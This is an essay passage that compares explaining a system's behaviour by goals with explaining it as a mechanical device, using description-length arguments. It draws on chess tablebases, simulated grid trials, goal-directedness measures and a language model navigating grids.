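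Nobody has built Shannon's dictionary for the whole game, but chess programmers have built large parts of it for positions with few pieces. These endgame tablebases record the result of perfect play from every position they cover. The complete seven-piece tables take up 18.4 terabytes in the compressed Syzygy format. Lichess' *Op1* announces 63 tebibytes of tables for about 1.3% of eight-piece positions, all with a white and a black pawn facing each other on the same file. The seven-piece tables need only about a third of a bit per position, but even at that rate, Shannon's dictionary would take more than 10^42 bits.

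A table also has to be rebuilt if the goal changes slightly. Lichess lists three ways to measure the distance to a win. One counts the moves to checkmate, another counts the moves to a winning capture or promotion, and the third counts the moves to any winning capture or pawn move. They can favour different moves in the same position. In a planner, switching between them changes a line or two of the utility function. A utility function that counts only wins, draws and losses leaves many moves tied because, as Shannon remarks, the smallest winning advantage is then as good as mate in one.

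A table that a short program can generate has low Kolmogorov complexity, however large its file is. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, the programmer syzygy released a program that could in principle generate all 2,520 eight-piece tables, which would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes. It generated the table for four knights against two rooks, about 25 gigabytes, in 5 hours and 40 minutes. A device hypothesis may be any program, so it could include the generator instead of the table, and it would then be about as short as the goal hypothesis.

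Practical compression methods fall far short of this limit. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues tried decision trees, decision diagrams and logic minimisation in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, and none of these methods made the tables smaller than Syzygy does. The most effective way to compress the tables is to state the rules and the goal and recompute the results from them.

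As with the maze, someone who only watches games has much less to explain than a complete table. Naming a move by its starting and finishing squares takes 12 bits, so one player's 40 moves take 480 bits. Suppose the player is perfect and chooses among ten equally good moves on average. A 6,232-bit program that predicts perfect play then leaves 3.3 residual bits per move, and saves more bits than its own length after about 18 games. But most of this saving comes from the rules of chess. A device hypothesis that includes the rules and treats all 30 legal moves as equally likely needs only 4.9 bits per move. The goal and planner save a further 1.6 bits per move, or about 63 bits per game.

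### When a simple rule is shorter than a planner

In an empty grid, the robot can take a shortest path from any cell by following the rule "go across to the goal's column, then go up or down to its row". If the rule takes 50 bits and the goal cell takes 13, this device hypothesis is 1,950 bits shorter than the goal hypothesis and predicts the same moves. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, designed an algorithm that searches for simple policies among the optimal ones. They tested it on a small navigation task for a mobile robot, and it found low-complexity policies that matched their intuition.

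The rule gradually loses its advantage as walls are added. A device hypothesis can keep the rule and add a list of exceptions. Listing 230 of the 10,000 cells, with the right move for each, takes about 1,950 bits. If the observer has the map, the planner gives the shorter description once the rule fails in more than about 230 cells. In the maze with random walls, a wall blocks the rule's move in about 2,100 of the 7,000 open cells.

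Some games also have short rules for perfect play. In Nim, the players take matches from several piles. Shannon explains that a player can write the size of each pile in binary, one number above the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is losing. A machine can play perfectly, without searching ahead, by always leaving its opponent in such a position. Some chess endings have explicit rules too, and in 1914 Torres y Quevedo built a machine that followed them to force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Shannon thought there was probably no simple exact rule for the whole game, because the rules of chess are so arbitrary and complicated.

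The bound on K(π*) is only an upper limit, so a complicated world can have a very simple best policy. Hernández-Orallo's example is an environment that produces incompressible observations and gives the highest reward for copying each one. The program "copy the input" predicts the same behaviour as a goal hypothesis that describes the whole environment, and it is far shorter.

The thermostat is a borderline case only if the planner's length isn't counted. Its goal can't predict anything without a planner and a world model in which the heater warms the room, and a 2,000-bit planner makes the goal hypothesis much longer than the rule "if it is too cold, start heating". More data doesn't help the goal hypothesis, even if it comes from other houses, because the rule already predicts every output in all of them. If an electrician connects the thermostat to a cooler by mistake, the thermostat will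 turn the cooler on when the room is cold and make the room colder. The rule predicts this without any changes, but the goal hypothesis has to add a false belief about the equipment.

A goal is even less useful for explaining the falling stone. Newton's laws predict its parabolic path from only its initial position and velocity and one constant for gravity. The goal of reaching the ground predicts that path only if we add limits on how the stone can move. If those limits are Newton's laws, they leave the planner nothing to choose, so the goal and planner make the explanation longer without predicting anything more.

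Another goal does pick out the parabola. By the principle of least action, a stone travelling between two given points in a given time follows the path that minimises its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the journey. But to predict the path, a hypothesis based on this goal has to include where and when the stone lands, as well as a planner to find the minimum.

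## What happened when both kinds of description were scored on simulated behaviour?

The bit counts for mazes and chess are theoretical calculations. Orseau and colleagues scored both kinds of hypothesis on actual paths in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A triangle moves through the grid one cell at a time. Because the experimenter dictates its path, the triangle has no inner workings against which to check a verdict, and the scores show only which class of hypotheses predicts its moves better.

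A device in these trials is a table that sets the triangle's next move according to what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons) and which way the triangle last moved. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, different tables. Naming one of them outright takes 48 bits. The device mixture instead counts how often each move has followed each situation, adds one to every count, and predicts in proportion, so situations that never come up add no bits. The first time a situation comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move there six times out of six, that move has a probability of 7/10.

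The goal mixture has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon, and it averages over possible rates at which the planner makes errors. Choosing among the four goals adds at most 2 bits, and the bits needed to describe the planner and the map aren't counted. The goal mixture also uses the triangle's exact position, while the tables use only the cell ahead, so the two kinds of description don't start with the same information.

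### The scores

Orseau and colleagues score each mixture by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole path. Scores are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and lower is better. The last column converts the winning margins to bits.

| Path | Device mixture (nats) | Goal mixture (nats) | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 28 bits |
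| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 25 or 37 bits |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Goal, 10 bits |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Goal, 17 bits |
| Changing goals midway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Goal, 49 bits |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 4 bits |

Two of the rows contain errors. For circling, the counting rule gives 18.08 nats if the triangle turns at every step. That figure also fits the printed margin of 19.40 nats, so the printed 18.01 is probably a misprint. The discrepancy is larger for wall-following, where the scores differ by 25.46 nats but the printed margin is 17.24. At least one of those three numbers must be wrong, and the paper doesn't include enough information to tell which. The device wins by a wide margin either way.

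The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. The margin is larger on the clumsy route to the blue balloon because the longer route gives the goal more moves to predict, even though some of those moves were wrong. If the triangle never bumped into a wall, 15 of its 66 moves must have taken it further from the balloon, since each wrong move adds two steps to the journey. Treating all four moves as equally likely would give a log loss of 91.5 nats over the 66 steps. The tables reduce that by 8 nats, and the goals reduce it by 19.5.

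The same comparison changes the meaning of the result for random moves. The formula puts the probability of a device at 92%, but both mixtures predicted the moves worse than equal probabilities for all four would have, which give a log loss of only 138.6 nats over 100 steps. Because the formula has to divide all its probability between the two classes, the 92% means only that the tables predicted the random moves less badly than the other mixture did.

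When the triangle changes goals, the result depends on whether the model allows the change. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the model requires a single goal throughout, the goal mixture's score is 92.14 nats and the device description does better by 40 bits. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). When the goal stays the same, this worsens the score by less than 7 bits over 100 steps. On this path it improves the goal mixture's score by 89 bits, so the goal mixture beats the device description by the largest margin in the table.

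Allowing goals to change is a reasonable extension, since people do change their minds. But the device class got no extension, such as memory of more than one earlier move or information about the triangle's position. The 49-bit lead is therefore that of a fairly flexible set of goals over a rather rigid set of tables.

### Adding the planner's length

Orseau and colleagues didn't include the planner's length in the goal description's score. Including the 2,000-bit planner assumed for the robot's maze turns the goal description's 10-bit lead on the direct route into a deficit of 1,990 bits, and its 49-bit lead on the path with a change of goal into a deficit of 1,951 bits.

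The result hardly depends on the 2,000-bit figure. IOCCC's *Most functional*, a page from a contest for obscure C programs, lists program sizes in binary lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs can be extremely short. A program that finds prime numbers takes 167 bits, and one that interprets the language takes 232. A planner has to simulate moves, compare routes and remember the best one, so it is very unlikely to fit into 49 bits, let alone 10.

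The scores also leave out the length of the device description's program, the rule that counts moves and turns the counts into probabilities. The comparison therefore depends on how much longer the planner is than this rule. The goal description would still win on the direct route only if the planner were at most 10 bits longer, and with a change of goal only if it were at most 49 bits longer. It seems implausible that a search routine and a tally are so close in length, even before adding the bits for the map if the observer doesn't have it.

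On runs this short, all three wins for goal descriptions depend on leaving the planner's length out of the score. Longer runs could reverse the result again. If the goal description gained another 10 bits on every trip to the magenta balloon, it would take about 200 trips to make up for a 2,000-bit planner. The route to the blue balloon, at 17 bits per trip, would take about 120. The real numbers would differ, because the tables keep learning from trip to trip.

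These would still be wins only over tables with 24 entries. In the grid trials, Orseau and colleagues didn't use their mixture over all programs, which nobody could have run exactly. The trials show that the comparison gives sensible results when both classes are small, but they don't test what an observer with unlimited computing power would conclude.

### Scoring goals against random choice

Later work mostly dropped the device class. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It starts with a utility function and considers every average score that a system could achieve on it, from the worst to the best. For each score, it takes the policy that achieves that score and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is the advantage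 of whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

MEG = the maximum, over these policies, of the expected sum over decisions of [log P(decision) − log(1 / number of options)]

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best of the policies also gives that choice a probability of 80%, which scores an average of −0.50 nats per decision. A coin toss scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats (exactly 1 bit), the most that a choice between two options allows. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same MEG, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese's position.

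A thermostat would also get the maximum of 1 bit per decision if only one heater setting is best at each temperature. Its one-line rule is a much shorter explanation, but MEG doesn't compare the goal with any rule. A high score is evidence against random behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a device hypothesis would explain the behaviour better.

MEG doesn't penalise description length either. If the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of functions and keep the highest score, so enlarging the class can never lower the result. Orseau and colleagues' mixture divides its weight among the goals, so each additional goal leaves less for the others. MacDermott and colleagues say that earlier method uses a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, which is true of its theory but not of the balloon trials.

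They tried MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which a system has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 nats against the true reward when the goal was one square long and 16.8 when it was three, with a slight rise to 18.9 at four. A longer goal makes the task easier, and success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies do well at it. When they instead used a neural network with 256 hidden units to search for a utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 35 nats for all four lengths, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares and the network could fit a reward to just those.

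The goal saves about 46 to 51 bits. A network of this size has at least 512 weights, so recording them at only one bit each would take ten times as many bits as the goal saves. This comparison is a little unfair, because "reach one of these two squares" describes nearly the same reward in about 11 bits. Subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal alone might therefore leave most of the score, but subtracting those needed to describe the planner would eliminate it, as in the balloon trials.

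MacDermott and colleagues discuss the danger of fitting a goal to anything. With a rich enough class of utility functions over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class includes a *trivial reward* that rewards only what the policy already does. Their remedy is to define utility over other variables, such as the system's position, and they mention a penalty for complex utility functions only as an alternative.

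### Are such measures too permissive?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural definitions count too many things as goal pursuit. In a grid with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves optimally. The same is true of a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

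This doesn't work as an objection to MEG. When every policy achieves the same utility, the only policy left in the comparison is uniformly random choice, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that MEG gives zero when there is no cheese, but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it doesn't count against MEG, because none of the behaviours provides any evidence of that goal. Code length is a stricter measure. A goal that predicts nothing saves no residual bits, and stating it takes extra bits, so it scores worse than random choice.

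Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese today, and its behaviour so far may fit all of these. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and they don't propose a penalty for description length. Such a penalty would at least rank the candidates by favouring the goal with the shorter description when two goals predict the same moves. The ranking would still depend on the choice of computer, so this answers only part of their objection.

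They also object that when two mice have to reason about each other, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. That is a serious problem for using MEG in practice, but not for an observer with unlimited computing power.

### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The prompt contained the whole map and named the goal. They compared each move with the best moves found by a search algorithm. The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. When they added a key that opened nothing, the key distracted the model, which picked it up in 17% of runs and made 75% of its wrong moves towards it.

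The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from a false map. But predictions from the reconstructed maps matched 82.5% of the moves overall, compared with about 87% for the real map. An observer who used the reconstructed maps instead of the real one would also need extra bits to describe them.

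Arghal and colleagues don't penalise description length or test a device hypothesis, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how many bits a goal hypothesis would save. Where only one move is best, 78.7% accuracy leaves about 1.1 residual bits per move, compared with 2 bits for random choice. Saving 0.9 bits per move would offset the length of a 2,000-bit planner after about 2,200 moves. Arghal and colleagues recorded 600 runs on the largest grids, so four such moves per run would be enough. Unlike the balloon trials, this record is long enough for a goal hypothesis to beat random choice even with the planner's length included. A device program containing the same planner would save as many bits.

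## Can a goal hypothesis win when every program counts as a device?

A planner is a program. If any program can be a device, then some devices contain planners, and for every goal hypothesis there is a device that predicts exactly the same outputs. The goal hypothesis's lead over the device hypotheses therefore can't grow forever.

### The ceiling on the goal's lead

Suppose the observer puts a Solomonoff prior on goals, so that a utility function u with a program of ℓ(u) bits has the weight 2^(−ℓ(u)) in the goal mixture G. Suppose also that a c-bit program can do the planning. It reads the program for u and the history so far, and returns the probabilities that the policy π(u) gives to the next output. (This requires a computable planner, which some theories of ideal agents don't have.)

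Now put the planner's program in front of the program for u. The result is one program of c + ℓ(u) bits that turns histories into probabilities for the next output, which makes it a device. Its predictions are those of π(u), and its weight in the device mixture D is 2^(−c−ℓ(u)), or 2^(−c) times the weight of u in G. D contains one such device for every goal in G, together with many other devices, whose contributions can't be negative. Leaving out the others gives

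D ≥ the sum over all goals u of 2^(−c) × w(u) × π(u)(outputs | inputs) = 2^(−c) × G

So G is never more than 2^c times D, which limits the lead to c bits. The argument doesn't depend on the number of steps, so this limit holds for any number of observations. If the observer lacks the map, each goal hypothesis also includes a program for the world model, and the matching device includes a copy of that program.

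Orseau and colleagues themselves point out that a Solomonoff prior over devices already contains an "interpreter" for all agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length to the description. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the more general theorem behind this for sequences without inputs. The Solomonoff prior of any string is at least 2^(−K(ρ)) times the probability that ρ gives it, where ρ is any computable probability distribution and K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A mixture of goals can serve as ρ, so adding more goals to the mixture raises the limit on a goal hypothesis's advantage only slightly, provided that a short program can generate them all.

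The ceiling can still be very high. With the 2,000-bit planner assumed for the robot, the odds could reach 2^2,000, or about 10^602 to 1. If the observer has the maps, a goal hypothesis whose planner doesn't add to its length leads by close to 2,000 bits once the robot has crossed about 23 mazes. The lead then stops growing because a device with its own planner has predicted well enough to make up for its extra length, so both mixtures now predict the robot equally well.

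The lead often stops growing much earlier, because a short rule can produce the same behaviour as the planner. In the empty grid, the simple rule for reaching the goal cell takes only 50 bits more than the goal alone, so the lead stops growing at about 50 bits, or odds of about 10^15 to 1, even if the planner's bits aren't counted.

### Who pays for the planner?

An observer can count the planner's length in both classes. A goal hypothesis is then a complete program of c + ℓ(u) bits, and its weight falls to 2^(−c−ℓ(u)). Call the mixture with these weights G′. Every term in G′ is also a term in D, so G′ never exceeds D. The lead therefore never rises above zero, and the probability of a goal never exceeds 50%.

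A result of 50% arises when nearly all of D comes from devices that contain the planner and a goal. The observer is then confident that the robot is heading for the charging point, but the formula splits that confidence between two names for the same programs.

An observer can easily remove the penalty for the planner by accident. The weights in G′ add up to at most 2^(−c), and the penalty disappears if the observer rescales them to add up to 1 and then gives the goal class a prior probability of one half. Applying the penalty therefore amounts to giving the goal class prior odds of 1 to 2^c instead of even odds.

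A goal hypothesis can have a large lead only if it may use a planner without counting the planner's length and devices may not. It's hard to see why an observer with unlimited computing power would adopt that rule. The best argument for leaving out the planner's length is that a device's length leaves out the universal computer that runs it. An observer that plans its own actions already has a planner, so perhaps it should leave that out too. But then it can add the planner to its programming language as a single instruction, which devices can also use. The interpreter constant drops from 2,000 bits to the few bits needed to call the instruction, which lowers the limit on the goal hypothesis's lead. Experience of other systems that plan doesn't increase the lead either, because it raises the weight of devices that plan just as much.

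### Turning a device into a goal

The translation also works in the other direction. For any deterministic device d, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each step where the output is the one d would give, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute this trivial reward by running d on the history and comparing the outputs, so it is only a few instructions longer than the program for d. Let k be the length of these extra instructions.

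A planner with this utility function will copy d exactly. At every step it can collect 1 by giving the output d would give, and any other output loses a point that no later output can win back. Copying d is therefore the only optimal policy, so the goal hypothesis makes the same predictions as the device hypothesis but needs k extra bits. If the observer also counts the bits for the planner, it needs k + c extra bits.

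The goal hypothesis needs slightly more bits if the observer has to learn how often the planner slips. Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates from 0 to 1 with equal weight. This gives a run of T steps without a slip or a tie a probability of 1/(T + 1), which adds log₂(T + 1) bits. That is about 7 bits for 100 steps and 20 for a million. An observer who gives half the weight to an error rate of exactly zero would add only 1 bit, however long the run. For a deterministic system, then, the lead can't rise above c or fall much below −k − log₂(T + 1).

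McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove a similar result, but the trivial part is the choice of environment. In their framework, a system's goal is to succeed at least once, and the observer chooses the environment that the system supposedly believes in. For any deterministic policy, they construct a "testing environment" in which every step has a 3/4 chance of success as long as the system follows the policy. After a single deviation, success becomes impossible. The policy is certain to succeed eventually. A rival that deviates on the first step with probability p fails with probability at least p/4, because the first step brings no success a quarter of the time. The original policy is therefore uniquely optimal.

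A penalty for complicated goals wouldn't exclude this construction, because "succeed at least once" is a very short goal and the copy of the policy is in the world model. The observer has to count the bits in both the goal and the world model.

### Noisy systems

The two translations are not equally good when a system behaves randomly. A device can give any probabilities to the next output, but the planner in Orseau and colleagues' goal mixture makes errors at a constant rate and spreads them equally over all the outputs that aren't best.

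Suppose the robot makes the single best move 90% of the time, and whenever it slips, it moves to the left of the best direction because one wheel sticks. A device that contains the planner and a note about the wheel needs about 0.47 residual bits per move to record when the slips happen. A goal hypothesis with uniform errors needs a further 1.58 bits per slip, or about 0.16 bits per move, to record which of the three wrong moves the robot made. This deficit grows without limit, and would cancel even a 2,000-bit lead of the goal hypothesis after about 12,600 moves.

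An observer who considers every computable utility function can slow this loss by using one that lists the steps at which the robot should turn left. Such a goal hypothesis treats the slips as intended and predicts every move. The list takes about 0.47 bits per move, the same as the device's residual bits. Marking where the list ends takes roughly log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T more bits, or about 30 for a million moves.

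*Universal Learning Theory* (2011) points out that a mixture of deterministic programs is as rich as a mixture of probabilistic ones, up to a constant factor, because an average of deterministic predictions can reproduce any probabilities. The observer can likewise average over goals with different lists and predict left turns about 10% of the time, although each list alone soon runs out. A deficit remains, still with no upper limit. Relative to the correct device, the probability that any single goal hypothesis gives to the record almost certainly shrinks to zero, and so does the weighted sum of them all, although it shrinks very slowly.

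No choice of goal can make random behaviour uniquely optimal for a planner with unlimited resources. As McGregor and colleagues show, a policy that randomises is an average of other policies, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. Randomising can be the only optimal policy when the planner has limited resources. Their example is a driver who wants to turn off at the second exit but can't remember whether they have already passed one. A driver who always turns takes the first exit, and a driver who never turns misses both. If the driver turns with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, so tossing a coin is the best policy without memory, and the only one that does so well. An observer who allows for planners with limited memory can therefore use a goal to explain some random behaviour, but not the behaviour of a sticking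 wheel.

### Degenerate planners and opposite rewards

So far the planner has been fixed, and the observer has only had to find the goal. Anyone who wants to learn what people value from their imperfect behaviour has to infer both the planner and the goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer in this position. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so more data can't help.

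For any policy π, they describe three degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward that each produce π exactly. The first pairs a reward of zero everywhere with an "indifferent" planner that returns π whatever the reward is. The second pairs the trivial reward for π with a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third pairs the negative of the trivial reward with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

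All three are also within a small constant of the shortest possible explanation of this form. Running a pair's planner on its reward yields π, so the shortest pair that produces π can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. A few extra instructions turn that program into any of the degenerate pairs. A simplicity prior therefore can't give a person's real values and biases a large advantage over a planner that has no goal.

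The same method reverses the sign of a goal. If a planner and a reward produce π, then so do the negated reward and a planner that first flips the sign of whatever reward it receives. The robot may want to reach the charging point and plan well, or it may want to avoid the charging point and always choose the worst move for that goal. The second explanation needs only a couple of extra instructions, and since both make the same predictions, no observation will change the odds between them.

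These results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions between pairs never add more than some small number of bits. The theorem fails in a language designed to favour one pair. They consider what makes a language reasonable an open question. An observer could settle the sign of the goal by choosing a language in which planners that seek the worst outcome need very long descriptions, but the conclusion would then rest on an assumption rather than on evidence.

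They also conjecture that any pair that matches human judgement is well above the minimum complexity. A good account of someone's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, within and across cultures, about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Each of these judgements adds information that isn't in the policy. The conjecture is plausible for people, but the arguments for it are qualitative. It is much less plausible for the robot, because a planner and a goal cell may well be the shortest program for its behaviour across many mazes.

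Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a degenerate pair can still pass this test by using an indifferent planner in some situations and a trivial reward in the others. Penalising long running times doesn't help much, since an indifferent planner takes barely longer to run than the policy it returns. They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about planners or rewards that behaviour alone can't support. The goal mixture G already contains a strong one, because its planner always maximises utility. That excludes the indifferent planner and the planner that minimises utility, but not the trivial reward.

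### How big a lead can a trivial reward produce?

If trivial rewards are always available, the goal class can win even when the system has no goal in any interesting sense. How much a win means depends on its size and on which devices were compared.

A trivial reward can't beat a mixture of all programs by much. Anyone who has the reward's program can recover the policy by trying each output in turn and keeping the one that gets a reward of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that in most languages this takes little more than a loop and a comparison. If this code takes g bits, the proof of the ceiling also applies with the code in place of the planner, so trivial rewards alone can never give the goal class a lead of more than g bits.

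A lead far above g must therefore come from goals for which the planner looks ahead. When the planner's own length isn't counted, the robot's goal takes 13 bits per maze. A trivial reward for the same behaviour takes about 2,000 bits, because it has to include a copy of the planner to work out which move to reward. The large lead in the mazes is thus good evidence that the robot's behaviour has the structure of a plan. It isn't evidence against devices, since a device can include the same planner with 2,000 bits of code.

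If the observer counts the planner's length in every hypothesis, this difference disappears. The real goal with its planner, the trivial reward and the plain device program then have lengths within a small constant of each other, and which is shortest may depend on the programming language.

### Restricting the devices

Forbidding some devices can give a clearer result. Orseau and colleagues did this in their grid trials, where every device was a small table. *Finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states, are a larger restricted class. Under such a restriction, the class may contain no planner good enough for every maze, and the goal hypothesis's lead can then grow without limit as the robot solves larger mazes.

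But the restriction also lets trivial goals win. Suppose a robot in a featureless room has a sensor reading that never changes, and its moves spell out the digits of π in base 4, with one direction for each digit. A finite automaton with a constant input must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, but the digits of π never settle into a repeating pattern. Tables and small automata predict them about as well as chance, which leaves about 2 residual bits per move. A utility function that rewards the next digit of π predicts every move. The goal class therefore gains about 2 bits per move, apart from a small loss from learning the error rate, even though the "goal" is just for the robot to do what it does.

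Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar danger for device priors that penalise running time. Their framework gives goal-pursuers the Bellman equation, the rule for working backward from later values to earlier ones, "for free", so everything may look like an agent. They suggest lowering the weight of a goal from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to 2^(−2ℓ(u)). This heavily penalises trivial rewards that copy a long device. A 10,000-bit reward loses another 10,000 bits, while the robot's 13-bit goal loses only 13. The change does little about the robot that spells out π. If the reward for the digits takes 500 bits, the extra penalty is 500 bits, and the goal class makes that up in 250 moves.

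The observer could restrict the goals as well, for instance to utility functions that depend only on the robot's position at the end of a journey. That excludes the digits of π and is sensible for a robot that recharges itself. The observer then learns which of two chosen lists gives the shorter description, which can be useful. This doesn't determine what an observer who considers all programs should conclude, because that observer has no reason to ignore the programs left off the lists.

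### Looking for a goal inside the shortest program

Another approach is to accept that the shortest description will be a device and to look for a goal in its structure, instead of comparing the scores of goal and device hypotheses. If the shortest program for the robot's behaviour consists of a search routine, a slot for the map and the number of a cell, then it seems fair to say that the robot has a goal. The program already contains the planner, so there is no need to decide which hypothesis should include the planner's length.

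It is hard to define what it means for a program to contain a goal. A natural test is to change one part of the program and see whether the system pursues something else. In the robot's program, replacing the 13 bits for the charging point with those for another cell sends the robot there. But the rule for the empty grid also passes this test, because it has 13 bits for the destination, even though it does no planning. A stricter test might require the program to compare the consequences of different actions. The greedy planner with a trivial reward also does this, though only one step ahead.

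A short program doesn't have to keep the goal separate from the search routine. Merging them may save a few bits, and then no part of the program is the goal. Two programs of nearly equal length can be organised differently, and changing the universal computer can change which one is shorter. An observer who wants to look inside "the" shortest program has to decide which of these differences matter.

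Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which a program's code would show which goal an agent has, although its behaviour does not. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances from his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

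That works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a shortest program would have no helpful names. Even if a program labels a number as a chance of winning, nothing in the program guarantees that the number represents one. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of *symbol grounding*, which is how the symbols inside a system come to be about anything outside it.

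In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) give one exact definition of when a machine can be interpreted as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. They start with a machine whose internal state determines its output. An observer interprets the machine by assigning each internal state a belief, which consists of probabilities for the hidden states of an imagined world. The interpretation is consistent if every new input changes the belief as Bayes's rule requires, and if every output is optimal for the current belief and a chosen reward. In their worked example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, and the machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. When an observer reads the number as the probability of one of two hidden states, the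 machine solves a decision problem that Sondik published in 1978.

The definition is precise, but trivial interpretations also satisfy it. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a world whose hidden states are copies of the machine's own internal states. We can then interpret the machine as always certain of the current hidden state, and reward only the output it actually gives in that state. Its beliefs change correctly and its outputs are optimal, so every deterministic machine counts as an agent. But the definition is also too strict, because it excludes systems that only approximate Bayes's rule, presumably including all animals. Biehl and Virgo present it as an example of what an answer could look like, and expect other starting assumptions to give other notions of an agent.

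No other definition has won general acceptance. In September 2026, Levine still left precise definitions of goal and belief for mathematicians to supply. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. Researchers have trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from the internal activity of neural networks, but the problem of how finely to specify a goal arises with a classifier just as it does for an outside observer.

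Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on prior commitments, including a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without such a principle, a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They mention Occam's razor as a possible principle, but consider the choice among such principles arbitrary. That seems too strong for the rock, because giving it a goal only makes its description longer. But they are right about cases where the descriptions with and without a goal are close in length. Which one is shorter can then depend on the choice of computer and on whether the planner's length counts as part of the goal hypothesis.

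Challenging Orseau and colleagues, McGregor and colleagues question whether an observer can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour even in principle, since every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and environment. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a goal description always exists. Orseau and colleagues accept that too, and their method compares how well goal and device descriptions predict behaviour. The translation bounds are a more serious problem for the method. For a deterministic system and an observer who considers all programs, they limit the difference between the two classes to a constant plus a logarithmic term, and the size of the constant depends on the observer's own conventions.

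McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) acknowledge in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, that their framework gives no way to tell which of the many permissible goals is better or more natural. They add that it will rarely be useful to say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. They suspect that the answer may lie in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power.

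## Is there a measure of goal pursuit that works with unlimited computing power?

Explaining a system by its goals and explaining it as a device tie because a device can contain a planner. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, proposed a measure of goal pursuit that avoids this tie. In her measure, the system faces a planning problem that no program can solve exactly.

### Kosoy's correction

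Kosoy asked whether an observer who knows only a policy can tell whether it pursues a goal, and which one. The simplest test is whether the policy is optimal for some utility function and some *prior*, a weighted mixture of possible environments that serves as a system's world model and represents its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Every policy passes this test, because the utility function can be trivial, or the prior can be weighted towards environments where any departure from the policy leads to disaster.

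She then considered limiting the complexity of the utility function U and the prior ζ (zeta). The effect of a fixed limit would depend on the choice of computer, so it seemed better to require the policy to be far more complex than U and ζ together. But the policy can be described as "the optimal policy for U and ζ", which takes only K(U) + K(ζ) + c bits, where c is again the planner's length. The policy could therefore never be more than c bits more complex than U and ζ together. Kosoy concluded that description length alone couldn't make goal explanations informative, and she added penalties for running time and memory.

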